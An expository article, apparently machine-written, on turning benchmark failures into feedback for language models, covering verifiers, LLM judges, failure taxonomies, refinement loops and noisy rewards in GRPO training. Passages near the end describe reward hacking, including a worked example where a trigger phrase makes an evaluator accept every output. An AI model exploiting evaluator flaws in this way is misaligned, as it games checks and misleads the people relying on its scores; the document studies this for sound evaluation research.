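# Turning Benchmark Failures into Feedback That Improves Language Model Outputs

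## Failure signals, feedback loops, verifiers and judges

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for grading the answers, and usually publish only the share of tasks each model passed. Grading often produces more information, such as the error message from a failed software test or a human marker's comments. A failure signal is any information that an evaluation returns about a failed output, from a bare "wrong" to an explanation of what the error is and where it occurs. Many systems feed these signals back to the model that wrote the output, or into its training, to improve later outputs. It is harder than it seems to establish whether the content of the signal causes any improvement.

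### Sixty failures

In an invented benchmark of 200 short writing tasks, a model passes 140 and fails 60. Someone reads the failures and sorts them into four groups: 22 break a length limit, 9 ignore the required format, 17 contain a factual error and 12 leave out something the task asked for. Each group is a failure category, and together they make a failure taxonomy.

One of the 17 factual failures is a notice about the closure of a town library. The task was to write a notice of at most 120 words from a fact sheet, giving the closing date, the reopening date and the address of the temporary branch. The model's notice has 112 words and covers all three points, but it gives the reopening date as 3 June instead of the fact sheet's 13 June. An evaluation could return any of the following.

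| Form of signal | Content for the library notice |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail |
| Score | 6 out of 10 |
| Category | Factual error |
| Location | Second sentence, "3 June" |
| Explanation | The reopening date is earlier than the one on the fact sheet |
| Correction | Replace "3 June" with "13 June" |

Researchers have drawn up similar lists for other tasks. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie et al., 2025) distinguishes four kinds of feedback on a chain of reasoning steps: whether every step is right, the position of the first wrong step, a correction of that step, and a demonstration of all the correct steps. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses three kinds of critique of a mathematical answer: a bare statement that it is incorrect, the same statement with the right answer, and a step-by-step assessment ending in a verdict. *Annotating Errors in English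 Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) records the type of error, the highlighted words and a comment, and marks whether the comment is a direct correction ("Change 'eat' to 'ate'") or a hint ("Change 'eat' to the past tense").

A model that receives the correction "13 June" can copy it into the notice without being able to spot a wrong date, so the repaired notice is weak evidence that the model can do more than copy. The category "factual error" is little help in fixing this one notice, but a developer who counts 17 factual errors among 60 failures knows where to work.

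### Generators, verifiers and judges

The generator is the model or agent whose outputs the feedback is meant to improve. An agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that let it carry out a task in several steps. The evaluator grades the outputs and can be a program, another language model or a person.

A programmatic verifier is a program that checks an output by applying fixed rules, running the output, or checking a formal proof. In writing tasks, the idea goes back to *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as a minimum number of words or a keyword that must appear three times. On such tasks, a verifier can return more than a verdict. The verifier for length tasks in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues,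 2026) lists the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or cut, and any required phrases missing from the draft. Even a word count depends on conventions, such as whether "re-opening" is one word or two, and Jiang and colleagues fixed these rules in advance.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common set-ups: the judge scores a single response after writing out its reasoning, picks the better of two responses, or grades a response against a reference answer. Judges can assess qualities that rules cannot express, but they also make errors. One such error is self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs.

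Developers often give a judge a rubric, which is a list of written criteria to mark separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts judging designs by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic judgement is one overall grade. Analytic criteria score separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. Atomic criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the notice give 13 June as the reopening date?" for the library notice. Atomic criteria are useful as feedback largely because a failed item nearly locates the error.

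Of the four categories, a program can check length and format. It can check for omissions only when the missing item is a fixed string, such as "14 Mill Street" in the notice. It cannot easily tell whether a complaint letter omits an apology. Factual errors mostly need a judge or a person. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the checks in nearly the same way, using code for length, format and keyword constraints and a language model for everything else, including style and content.

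The reopening date looks like an exception, since the fact sheet supplies the right answer. But suppose a program searches the notice for "13 June". It rejects a correct notice that says "June 13th". It accepts a notice that gives 13 June as the closing date. The first mistake is a false negative, a good output that the evaluator rejects, and the second is a false positive, a bad output that the evaluator accepts. (Readers who know these terms from medicine, where a positive test finds the disease, have to turn them round.)

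Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define the false-positive rate as the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of good outputs that it rejects. Suppose a careful reader rechecks all 200 outputs and finds that 6 of the 60 recorded failures were good and 10 of the 140 recorded passes were bad. The evaluator then accepted 10 of the 64 bad outputs, a false-positive rate of about 16 per cent, and rejected 6 of the 136 good ones, a false-negative rate of about 4 per cent. In a feedback loop, the 6 false negatives make the generator revise good outputs, while the 10 false positives produce no failure signal.

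The designer chooses what counts as a bad output. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

### Four places where a signal can act

An early survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), sorted correction methods by whether they act during training, during generation, or after the answer is complete. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by what they change: the model itself, its prompt and memory, its tools, or how its parts are connected. Failure signals are mostly applied in four places.

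The nearest place to apply feedback is the answer itself. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages: the model writes a first response, some source produces feedback on it, and a model writes a refined response from the task, the first response and the feedback. The stages can repeat; Jiang and colleagues allow up to eight revisions and stop at the first draft that meets every constraint. The feedback may come from the generator itself or from outside, and *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark graded by checklists, tests the two cases separately as self-refinement and guided refinement. In both cases, the feedback improves only the current answer, so a model that corrects the date in a library notice is no more likely to get the next notice right.

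A more lasting change is to edit the prompt or an agent's code. An editor, usually a language model, reads one or more failures and rewrites the instructions that the generator follows on every task. For the 17 factual errors, an editor might add the line "Check every date against the source before finishing." *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops in which the editor receives the current instruction, a task description and four failures, then writes four new versions. The loop keeps the highest-scoring one if it beats the current version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system for improving coding agents, edits code instead. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes how a reasoning model reads the log of a failed task and proposes an improvement, a coding agent implements it in the agent's own code, and a benchmark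 scores the result.

Developers can also use failure signals to choose training data. A developer who sees 22 length failures can write several thousand new tasks with word limits and train on good answers to them. Developers can also use the checker to build the data. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, sampled answers from five models, ran checking functions over them and paired answers that met every constraint with answers that broke at least one. Training on such pairs raises the probability of the first kind of answer relative to the second.

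Finally, the signal can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. When an automatic check of each output supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi set out as follows. The model writes a group of answers to one task, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm computes for each answer

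advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

with a small constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight library notices and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing notice has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, and training shifts probability accordingly. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

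The reward also reduces the signal to a number. Peng and colleagues average two 0-or-1 results, one from code and one from a judge. Under that rule, the notice with the wrong date earns 0.5 because it passes on length and format but fails on content, and the words "3 June" are not part of the calculation. Critique-GRPO adds written critiques to the numerical reward to get around this limit.

### Why a higher score does not show that the feedback worked

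Suppose one of these loops runs on the 200 tasks and the number of passes rises from 140 to 165. The feedback may not have caused the gain. The edits might have helped regardless of which failure the editor saw, selection might have kept variants that happened to work, or the editor might simply have produced more working variants. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) complained that agent researchers had drawn mistaken conclusions about where their accuracy gains came from.

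The simplest alternative explanation for an improvement after feedback is that the generator had more attempts. If a fresh draft of each failed task has a 30 per cent chance of passing, then three fresh drafts contain at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. About 39 of the 60 failures would be fixed without the generator reading any feedback. The evaluator's verdict would still be used to pick out the good draft, but its explanation and the failure category would have no effect. Blind resampling controls for this by generating the same number of new drafts from the original prompt. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, a study of program repair, İşcan (2026) gives every condition four rounds with one new program in each. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compares feedback from a teacher model with self-feedback and unguided retry. Kamoi and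 colleagues ask for still stronger baselines that use comparable compute, such as taking a majority vote over many answers, or generating many answers and ranking them.

"Comparable cost" can be defined in more than one way, because feedback makes prompts longer. İşcan equalises the number of outputs but not the cost of processing the prompts, so if feedback and resampling tied under that rule, resampling would still be cheaper.

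A weak first prompt can also make a feedback loop look more effective than it is. If the first prompt omits the 120-word limit and the feedback mentions it, the improvement comes from stating the task in full. Kamoi and colleagues therefore require the strongest first prompt the experimenter can write. They also rule out feedback built from the answer key when testing what a model could do in ordinary use, where there is no answer key.

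Experimenters use a placebo to test whether the content of the feedback mattered. Resampling cannot test this, because a prompt with feedback also differs from one without it in length, layout and tone. İşcan keeps the failed program, the instruction, the template and the number of bullet points, but replaces the facts observed when the program ran with generic bullets. Other conditions contain only the failed program or only the facts, so that each part of the packet is tested separately. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) keeps the template and the counts of detected faults but reassigns the fault identifiers at random. *MetaShare* (2026), a system in which agents share records of past changes, has a control that attaches true descriptions to the wrong records. In the running example, the editor would receive a genuine remark about a missing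 apology, written about another text but attached to the library notice. Shuffled feedback is a more demanding placebo than generic bullets because it is specific and plausible, and may even help by accident.

The need for such controls is easy to overlook in prompt rewriting, where the written criticism is called a "textual gradient" in one family of methods, after the quantity that determines which way a training algorithm adjusts a model's weights. The name implies that the criticism determines the direction of the edit. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption.

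He's own design needs no placebo. The experimenter draws one failure at random, shows it to the editor, and compares the revised prompt's result on that failure with its results on the failures the editor did not see. Suppose the experimenter draws the library notice. The revised prompt fixes it, fixes 8 of the other 16 factual failures and 12 of the 43 failures in other categories, and breaks 12 of the 140 tasks that used to pass. These counts give three quantities.

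- Directedness is the target's outcome minus the repair rate of all the other failures: 1 − 20/59, or 0.66.
- Category-level spread is the repair rate in the rest of the target's category minus the rate elsewhere: 50 per cent minus 28 per cent, or 22 points.
- Net score change is repairs minus breakages over all tasks: (21 − 12)/200, or 4.5 points.

A single revision can't establish whether the failure the editor saw influenced the edit, but if it had no influence, directedness should average zero over many random draws. He acknowledges that a prompt that repairs every failure equally, perhaps by removing a shared cause, has no directedness even though it may be the best edit of all. He therefore adds experiments with planted faults, so that the cause of many failures is known. A second design keeps the target failure fixed and varies which failure the editor sees: the target itself, another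 from the same category, or one from a different category.

These comparisons all concern the feedback, whereas Jiang and colleagues study the generator's ability to use it. They give different models the same starting draft, the same number of revisions, and feedback that is complete and correct by construction, so the evaluator cannot be the cause if a model fails to improve the draft.

Selection can also raise scores when no prompt has improved. Suppose an editor writes four new prompts and none of them changes the true pass rate of 70 per cent. By chance, each prompt's number of passes on 200 tasks varies around 140 with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The best of four independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the loop will keep a prompt with about 147 passes and record a gain of seven. The effect is smaller but still present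 when the prompts are tested on the same tasks, because their scores are then correlated.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the candidates' true effects vary with standard deviation *s*, and the measurement error specific to each candidate has standard deviation *e*. The measured gain of the best-looking candidate then exceeds its true gain on fresh tasks by an average of *e*²κ/√(*s*² + *e*²), where κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate. This overstatement grows with the number of candidates and shrinks when they are measured on more tasks.

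A loop that keeps only apparent gains can record progress while performance declines. If a rewrite's true effect is a loss of one standard error, chance will make it look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, the recorded gain averages half a standard error, although the rewrite lowers the true score by a full standard error.

Overfitting resembles selection luck but has a different remedy. The system really has changed, but the change helps only on the tasks it has seen. For example, adding the sentence "The library reopens on 13 June" to a prompt achieves a target repair but is useless elsewhere. Averaging over repeated runs cancels out luck but not overfitting. Testing on tasks that the loop has never used reveals both. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and final versions on such tasks. In He's second study, the main question-answering setting has three separate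 sets: 180 questions that supply failures to the editor, 180 used only to choose between versions, and 240 for the final test. The held-out gain is the improvement on that last set.

The claim being tested determines how much the held-out tasks should differ from the old ones. Another 200 notices and letters would test whether the new prompt works on similar tasks. Pyatkin and colleagues used a harder test, with 58 constraint types absent from the training data. In one experiment they also kept the constraint type but changed its range, training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20.

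A generator may have learned to raise the evaluator's score without improving what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Testing on new tasks won't expose this if the evaluator grading them has the same faults, because the same tricks will work there too. The final grade then has to come from a separate check. İşcan counts a repair only if the program passes both the tests quoted in the prompt and further tests that never appear in it.

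Researchers are also exposed to the winner's curse when they run a dozen comparisons and write up the most striking one. To guard against this, İşcan preregisters the hypotheses and the analysis, fixing both before generating the data. İşcan treats an unplanned contrast from an earlier stage only as a hypothesis, and measures it again on newly generated programs before drawing any conclusion from it.

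## Measurement studies: sorting benchmark failures into categories

One reader sorted the 60 failures in the running example into four groups. If a second reader would sort them differently, the count of 17 factual errors depends as much on the reader as on the generator, and a developer who spends a month improving factual accuracy may be working on the wrong problem.

### From a wrong answer to a taxonomy

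*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort failures into categories. ErrorMap is the procedure, and ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy it produced from the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets.

The procedure begins by giving an analyst model the task, one wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The analyst lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and quotes its evidence. Then it writes a short label, in its own words, for the first major error. For example, GPT-4o answered a medical question about what the drug Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient and described the drug's use and side effects, but listed none of the inactive ingredients. The analyst labeled this error "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

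Free-form labels are too varied to count, so the next stage groups them. The model reads a batch of labels with their frequencies, proposes categories, revises the list as more batches arrive, and checks the final list for overlaps. In a separate pass it assigns every label to exactly one category. Repeating both steps within a category produces subcategories. (EvalTree, by contrast, groups a benchmark's tasks by the capability they require.)

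ErrorAtlas derived 17 categories from a sample of roughly 7,000 failures, about a tenth of the total. The largest category, "missing required element", accounted for 15.6 per cent of the errors and covers answers that leave out part of what the task required, like the 12 omissions in the running example. Misread specifications followed at 11.5 per cent, then logical reasoning errors at 9.1 per cent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that omissions are frequent enough to deserve far more attention than researchers have given them.

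Most of the validation relies on a second model, which accepted 91 per cent of the individual analyses it checked. When given an error with its assigned category and a randomly chosen alternative, it chose the assigned one 92 per cent of the time. This second test is lenient because a random alternative is usually implausible. For example, a missing ingredient list is clearly not a "unit conversion error". It would be harder to choose between "missing required element" and "specification misinterpretation", which are easy to confuse.

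Rewording the analyst's prompt was a harder test. The researchers read 100 pairs of labels, each pair written for the same failure under different prompts. In 75 pairs, the labels overlapped or differed only in how specific they were, while in the other 25 they described different errors.

The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. A rerun with a reworded prompt and a larger sample recovered 88 per cent of the original categories, but one with a smaller model and half the original sample recovered only 52 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. This similarity supports using the category totals, but two sortings can have the same totals and still disagree about many individual failures.

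### Is it formatting or weak reasoning?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues judged about 44 per cent of errors on MMLU-Pro and two other reasoning benchmarks to be only weakly related to reasoning. That figure includes computation errors, which made up 22 per cent of all errors and include faulty derivations. It would be much lower if derivations counted as reasoning. The paper opens by warning that a wrong answer may come from bad formatting rather than weak reasoning, but its data offer little support for this example, since just 2 of some 2,700 errors were formatting errors.

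Formatting matters more in some multi-agent systems, where the next component has to be able to read a model's output. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that prompts a model to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. With a small Qwen model, format errors caused 57 per cent of failures on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 53 per cent on MMLU-Pro. In those runs the system never produced a final answer, so the score was a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, and the model is now old, but a developer still can't assume that the share of failures caused by formatting in one system will hold for another.

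### How often people agree

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a fixed list of 14 failure modes. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe three groups of them:

- system design issues, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history;
- misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification;
- failures of verification, such as stopping too early or wrongly confirming success.

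The list comes from more than 1,600 traces (step-by-step logs of agent runs) across seven frameworks. A fixed list makes systems comparable but can miss failures peculiar to one system, so AdaMAST derives categories from a system's own traces.

MAST's developers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between human annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

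Suppose two readers sort the 60 failures into the four categories, their totals for each category match, and they agree on 51 failures, or 85 per cent. With the same totals, random sorting would give about 28 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.57/0.72, or about 0.79. A kappa of 0.88 is therefore high. But the developers reached it by revising the taxonomy over repeated rounds of annotation, and readers who receive only the finished definitions may agree less.

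In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 agent traces from web research and software repair tasks. They gave each error a location, evidence and a level of impact as well as a category. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42 per cent of the total, although the researchers had added constraints, such as output length limits, to the software agent's prompt to provoke errors.

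Deshpande and colleagues report how often reviewers changed an annotation instead of reporting kappa. Reviewers changed 5.6 per cent of the steps they reviewed in the software traces and 5.3 per cent in the research traces. These figures overstate agreement, because only about 29 per cent of all steps in the dataset contained an error, and it is comparatively easy to agree that a step has none. If every change concerned a step with an error, reviewers revised nearly a fifth of those steps. Reviewers are also more likely to accept an existing annotation than to arrive at the same one independently.

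*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures annotator agreement more directly, using 204 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Two annotators recorded their answers separately before discussing them. They agreed on the broad category in 94.6 per cent of runs, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.92 given how often each category occurred. They agreed on the subtype, one of 30, in 85.8 per cent of runs, and agreement on the step that caused the failure was also 85.8 per cent. The annotators were checking diagnoses that a model had proposed, which may have brought their answers closer together. Even so, trained people can evidently apply a well-defined taxonomy consistently.

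It takes them a long time. In TRAIL, annotating and verifying one trace took nearly two hours.

### Failures that fit two categories

Some disagreements come from the categories themselves. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises TRAIL for separating "Goal Deviation" from "Instruction Non-compliance", since an agent that abandons its task has done both. It also finds that annotators sometimes placed related errors in the tool call and sometimes in the model's output. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in ErrorAtlas. A model that writes "mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome" may have a fact wrong or have confused two molecules' roles.

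ErrorMap assigns each failure to one category, which keeps the totals simple but hides overlap between categories. MAST allows several failure modes per trace, so its counts add up to more than the number of failed runs.

The choice can change what a developer does. Suppose 5 of the 12 omissions in the running example happened because the model cut text to meet the length limit. A developer who files them under omission might add "Include every requested fact" to the prompt, but that instruction might only replace these five omissions with length failures.

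When a model invents the categories as it goes, they can differ from one run to the next. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro build a taxonomy one failure at a time, and repeated the process with the failures in four different orders. No two of the taxonomies shared a single subtype name. The longest run had 40 subtypes after 144 failures and was still adding more. Some of the difference was only in naming, since a judge could match each taxonomy to between 15 and 28 per cent of the human subtypes. ErrorMap may be more stable partly because it used large batches and its broad categories were compared by meaning.

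Finding rare failure categories takes many examples, even when the taxonomy is settled. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) drew random samples from 3,211 failed traces that already had labels. Fifty traces covered all 17 broader categories but only 81 per cent of the 26 finest labels, and covering 99 per cent took 2,000 traces. A benchmark with 60 failures can therefore reveal the main categories, but if a rare one is missing, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

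### Symptoms, causes and the first error

Now suppose a team of agents writes the library notice. At step 2, one agent copies the facts into notes but writes "3 June" instead of "13 June". At step 5, another agent drafts the notice from the notes. At step 7, a third compares the draft with the notes and approves it. The wrong date in the notice is a symptom of the copying mistake at step 2. Telling the drafting agent to copy dates more carefully would not help, because it copied the date correctly from the notes.

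*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an action in a failed run as a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place. In this hypothetical run, the earlier steps stay the same, but the later steps can change in response to the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, the researchers treat the earliest as the cause of the failure.

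In the library example, either correcting step 2 or adding a check against the original fact sheet at step 7 would fix the notice. The rule selects step 2, which makes sense for explaining the failure, since the mistake carried through to everything later. But step 2 isn't necessarily the best place for a repair, because a stronger check at step 7 might also catch mistakes that begin elsewhere.

TRAIL's traces contain 5.7 errors each on average, and counting every visible error can make one early mistake look like several independent problems. But the earliest error is not necessarily the cause of the failure. In one ErrorMap example, a model had to find every ordered triple of positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It stopped searching too soon, but this did no harm because it still found 10, 10 and 1, the only numbers that work. Its answer was wrong because it gave only one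 of the three possible orderings.

Often there is no error message to trace. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75 per cent of failures in multi-agent systems were silent, meaning the run finished normally but returned a plausible, unusable answer. When several judge models received only that answer and the correct one, they disagreed about the detailed type of failure. A final answer may not contain enough information to identify what went wrong earlier.

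### How well models find the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether models could do better with the whole log. They collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first annotations and settled these by discussion.

GPT-4o then attempted the same task. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5 per cent correct, and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time, with 14.2 per cent correct. Random guessing would score about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so GPT-4o did much better than chance on the agent but only slightly better on the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

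The totals were more useful. In one system, the experts found that the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent, and all three methods tested also attributed the most errors to it. This is encouraging for a developer deciding which component to work on, though a method that attributed every error to that agent would have given the same result.

TRAIL's results were similar. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent on identifying both the category and location of errors. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may do much better.

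CUADebug gave models a tool for inspecting individual steps, with screenshots from before and after each action. On the 144 failures of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of finding both the right subtype and the right step from 11.1 to 19.4 per cent, the best result in the study. Gemini's accuracy on the five broad categories was 53.5 per cent, but always answering "task reasoning and control" would have scored 52.8 per cent, because 76 of the 144 failures belonged to that category.

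### From a diagnosis to a repair

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a correct diagnosis helps the agent by restarting the 144 failed runs just before the step that had caused the failure. The agent completed 20 tasks (13.9 per cent) with only the history of the earlier run, and 46 (31.9 per cent) with a human diagnosis that included the category, the step, the evidence and a proposed correction. A judge found that the agent had avoided the original mistake in 75 runs, so avoiding it was often not enough to finish the task.

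Gemini's diagnoses led to 41 completed tasks, almost as many as human diagnoses did, even though they seldom matched the human label and step exactly. Part of the explanation may be that these runs restarted from the step Gemini had chosen. In a second experiment, every run continued from the same point, after the agent had used up its original 50 steps. The agent then completed 18 tasks without a diagnosis, 31 with Gemini's and 42 with a human's. Better diagnoses seem to help, but the prompts also differed in format, and no condition supplied the failure category alone, so the additional completed tasks could have come entirely from the proposed corrections.

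## Theory: what detailed feedback can save and what a faulty evaluator costs

For a simple enough task, one can calculate how much more a correction helps than a pass-or-fail verdict. Xu and colleagues do this with a model of a learner that tries one answer after another and reads feedback on each, but never sees a score. The learner begins with a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of the task, including which answers are right. After every attempt, it discards the hypotheses that the feedback contradicts. In the library example, the comment "the reopening date is too early" eliminates every hypothesis in which the library reopens on or before 3 June, while the verdict "fail" eliminates only those in which that exact notice would have passed.

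### From 100,000 attempts to 50

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, before each attempt, two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback about equally well but disagree about the score that attempt will get. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few attempts is enough to predict the scores of many others.

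Their main example is a task with L steps, each with S options, one of which is right. An answer scores 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Order of difficulty | With S = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| That position and the right step | L | 5 |
| All the right steps | Constant | 1 |

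With a verdict alone, each failure eliminates one of the 100,000 possible sequences. If the learner is told that step 3 is the first wrong one, it can keep steps 1 and 2 and try another option at step 3, so there are only 50 options to eliminate in total. The table gives orders of magnitude, and the exact counts are a little lower. A learner that tries the options in turn fails at most 45 times, nine at each step, and 22.5 times on average, whereas with verdicts alone it needs an average of about 50,000 attempts.

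Language models don't guess at random, so detailed feedback usually saves them far fewer attempts. Suppose a generator gets each of the five steps right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Blind resampling then takes 1.7 attempts on average to produce a fully correct answer, and naming the first wrong step only cuts this to 1.6. If the generator gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, naming the first wrong step cuts the average from about 410 attempts to about 13. Detailed feedback therefore helps most on long tasks that the generator almost never completes by luck.

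Marking every item separately can save even more. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the answer is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices. With only a verdict on the whole string, the learner has about a million strings to search. If the feedback marks each choice right or wrong, one attempt is enough because the learner can reverse every choice marked wrong. A rubric of atomic criteria is similar, except that a failed criterion usually has more than one possible fix.

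Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, feedback is no harder to learn from than scores if it distinguishes every pair of hypotheses that predict different scores. A failure category such as "factual error" meets this condition because it implies a fail. In their model, a category is therefore at least as useful as a pass/fail verdict, and how much more useful depends on how many hypotheses it rules out.

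### What the learner must be able to do

The savings depend mainly on how well the learner can interpret and use the feedback. The theoretical model assumes that the learner can tell whether a hypothesis fits a comment, can work out from a hypothesis which answers would score well, and includes the true hypothesis among those it considers. A language model may violate any of these assumptions. For example, a generator that reads "step 3 is wrong" but also rewrites steps 1 and 2 fails to use the information about where the error is.

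The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. The learner can recover from occasional random mistakes. But if its reading of the feedback is off by an average of Δ, the theory guarantees only that the loss per attempt eventually falls to the order of √Δ, rather than to zero.

Xu and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm, HELiX, which tries the most promising answer among the surviving hypotheses and stops exploring once the same answer is best under all of them. A version that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose and score hypotheses did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper. The experiment compared ways of using feedback but did not vary how detailed the feedback was, so it did not test the savings in the table.

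### How random errors weaken the training signal

In reinforcement learning, the feedback is usually a single number, which makes the cost of evaluator errors easier to calculate. Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate, and suppose that errors depend only on whether an output is truly good or bad. The evaluator rewards a good output with probability 1 − *b* and a bad one with probability *a*. The difference is

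J = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that ignores the output and tosses a coin.

GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. If a share *g* of the outputs is good, the mean is *a* + J*g* on average. Subtracting it gives

- for a good output, (1 − *b*) − (*a* + J*g*) = J(1 − *g*);
- for a bad output, *a* − (*a* + J*g*) = −J*g*.

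A perfect evaluator would give 1 − *g* and −*g*, so random errors multiply the signal by J. Gupta and Joshi give essentially the same derivation. In the running example, the evaluator has error rates of about 16 and 4 per cent, so it would keep 80 per cent of the signal.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) applied this to a whole training run in *Rate or Fate?*. The share of bad outputs shrinks when J is above zero, has no tendency to rise or fall when J is zero, and grows until bad outputs take over when J is below zero. They conclude that as long as J is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, so training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training without errors.

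To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8 per cent of held-out problems before training, 20.8 per cent after training with perfect verdicts, 13.4 per cent after training at J = 0 and 0.2 per cent after training at J = −0.1. These results support the boundary at J = 0, but the runs were too short to establish that noisy and clean training reach the same final error rate. Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and the researchers' analysis implies that the final error rate depends on J when this penalty is used.

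### Two evaluators with the same J

A strict evaluator never accepts a bad output but rejects 40 per cent of good ones. A lenient evaluator accepts 30 per cent of bad outputs and rejects 10 per cent of good ones. J is 0.6 for both.

Given 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones, the strict evaluator rewards 60 good outputs and no bad ones, while the lenient evaluator rewards 90 good and 30 bad. If the lenient evaluator's errors are random, training still favours good outputs, which are rewarded three times as often as bad ones. But with the lenient evaluator, unlike the strict one, the generator can learn to exploit false acceptances if it happens to produce whatever triggers them.

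The strict and lenient evaluators also differ when errors are random, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In large groups, the difference in advantage between good and bad outputs is J/σ. When only 10 per cent of outputs are good, this difference is 2.5 under the strict evaluator and 1.25 under the lenient one. In groups of eight, it is about 1.5 and 1.1, respectively. When most outputs are good, the difference is larger under the lenient evaluator.

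This may help to explain why, at J = 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model reached 16.0 per cent when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when they were all false positives. The model was wrong most of the time, and strictness helps in that case.

### When errors depend on the output

The derivation of J assumes that every bad output has the same chance of acceptance. An evaluator would violate this assumption if it passed every library notice containing the phrase "all dates checked". Suppose that, among notices without the phrase, it rejects all the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. If the phrase appears in 2 per cent of bad notices and almost no good ones, J is 0.88 before training.

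However, a notice with the phrase always passes, while an ordinary good notice passes 90 per cent of the time, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every notice contains it, the evaluator passes everything and J is zero. Measuring J before training would not have revealed this problem.

Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable if the generator produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one case they cite, a trigger word cut accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. In their survey, they found no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

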